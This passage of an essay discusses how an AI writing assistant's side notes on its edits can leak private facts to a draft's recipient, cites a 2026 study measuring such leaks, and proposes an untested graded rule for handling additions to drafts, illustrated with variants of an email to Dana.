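A note that an assistant writes alongside a draft can reach the recipient by accident. Suppose the assistant writes, "I left out your illness, as Dana doesn't need to know about it", above an email to Dana. A user in a hurry may copy the whole reply into the email and reveal the illness to Dana.

Zhang, Jiang and Zhang studied this kind of leak in *Nothing to See Here* (2026). They found 26,753 revision requests in public collections of chatbot conversations, and 8.8 per cent of the revised replies stated what the assistant had changed. In one example, a user asked the assistant to remove a password from code, and the assistant deleted it but repeated it in a comment about the deletion.

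They then tested six models on 100 tasks in which the user asked for an item and later withdrew it. About half of the replies mentioned the removal, and a reader who saw only the reply could work out the withdrawn item from about 13 per cent of them. Warning the model that its entire reply would go to the recipient helped, but 36.4 per cent of replies still mentioned an edit. Delivering only the body of the reply worked better. A reader could then work out the item from 0.6 per cent of replies in chats and 2.9 per cent of those from agents working with files. An email assistant should therefore keep notes and draft in separate boxes, with a "Copy" button that copies only the draft, though it is safer still not to mention the illness at all.

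### A graded rule

The following rule is a proposal that nobody has tested. It sorts additions by what happens if the principal overlooks them.

1. **Wording** goes into the draft without a flag.
2. **Necessary completions** go into the draft with a short note about anything the assistant had to choose or look up. If only the principal knows the answer, the assistant leaves a blank.
3. **New claims, commitments and opinions** stay out of the draft. The assistant may offer them beside it, with their source, if a reasonable principal might well want them.
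4. **Private facts** stay out of both the draft and the notes. If the text can't do its job without one, the assistant asks before drafting.

The five variants of the email to Dana test each part of the rule except the blank.

| Addition | What the assistant does | If the principal reads no notes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Apology for the inconvenience | Includes it as wording | Dana reads a courtesy |
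| (b) Late survey data as the cause | Offers it, with links to the messages | Dana gets no reason |
| (c) Discount of 10 per cent | Offers it only if the principal has raised the idea | Dana pays the full price |
| (d) The principal's illness | Leaves it out and does not mention it | Dana learns nothing about it |
| (e) Note that the date is a Saturday | Asks the principal whether "two days" means working days | Dana reads "two days late", as the principal wrote |

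At most three notes appear beside this email, and usually only two, because few principals will have mentioned a discount. A principal who reads none of the notes still sends a message close to what they typed.

The apology is the weakest entry, since it may read as an admission if Dana and the principal are in a dispute that the assistant doesn't know about. Flagging every apology would annoy the many people who apologize as a formality. A better solution is to use a courtesy that concedes nothing, such as "Thank you for your patience", and to include an apology only when the principal asks for one or habitually apologizes.

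The email doesn't need the Saturday note, though the note looks like a necessary completion. If the principal had typed "Tell Dana the new date", the email would need a date, and the assistant should write "Saturday" with a note that it had counted calendar days. A principal who overlooked that note might send the wrong date, so an assistant with real doubts about what the principal meant should ask first.

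The third part of the rule needs an exception for serious harm to other people, such as the guests at the wedding the caterer is catering. Leaving a visible blank for allergens in the menu is safer than offering to add them, because the caterer may ignore the offer.

Assistants will also put some additions in the wrong category. Treating every doubtful case as a new claim would produce the ten flags again. Often assistants can avoid the problem by not making the change, as with the student's "perhaps", which was grammatical where it stood.

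An agent that sends emails without approval can follow most of the rule, because an addition it suggests stays out of the email if the principal doesn't answer. Necessary completions are harder, since the principal will read the note about them only after Dana has read the email. The agent can safely fill in the title of the report if the principal owes Dana only one. If there are two reports and it isn't sure which is late, it should hold the email until the principal tells it.
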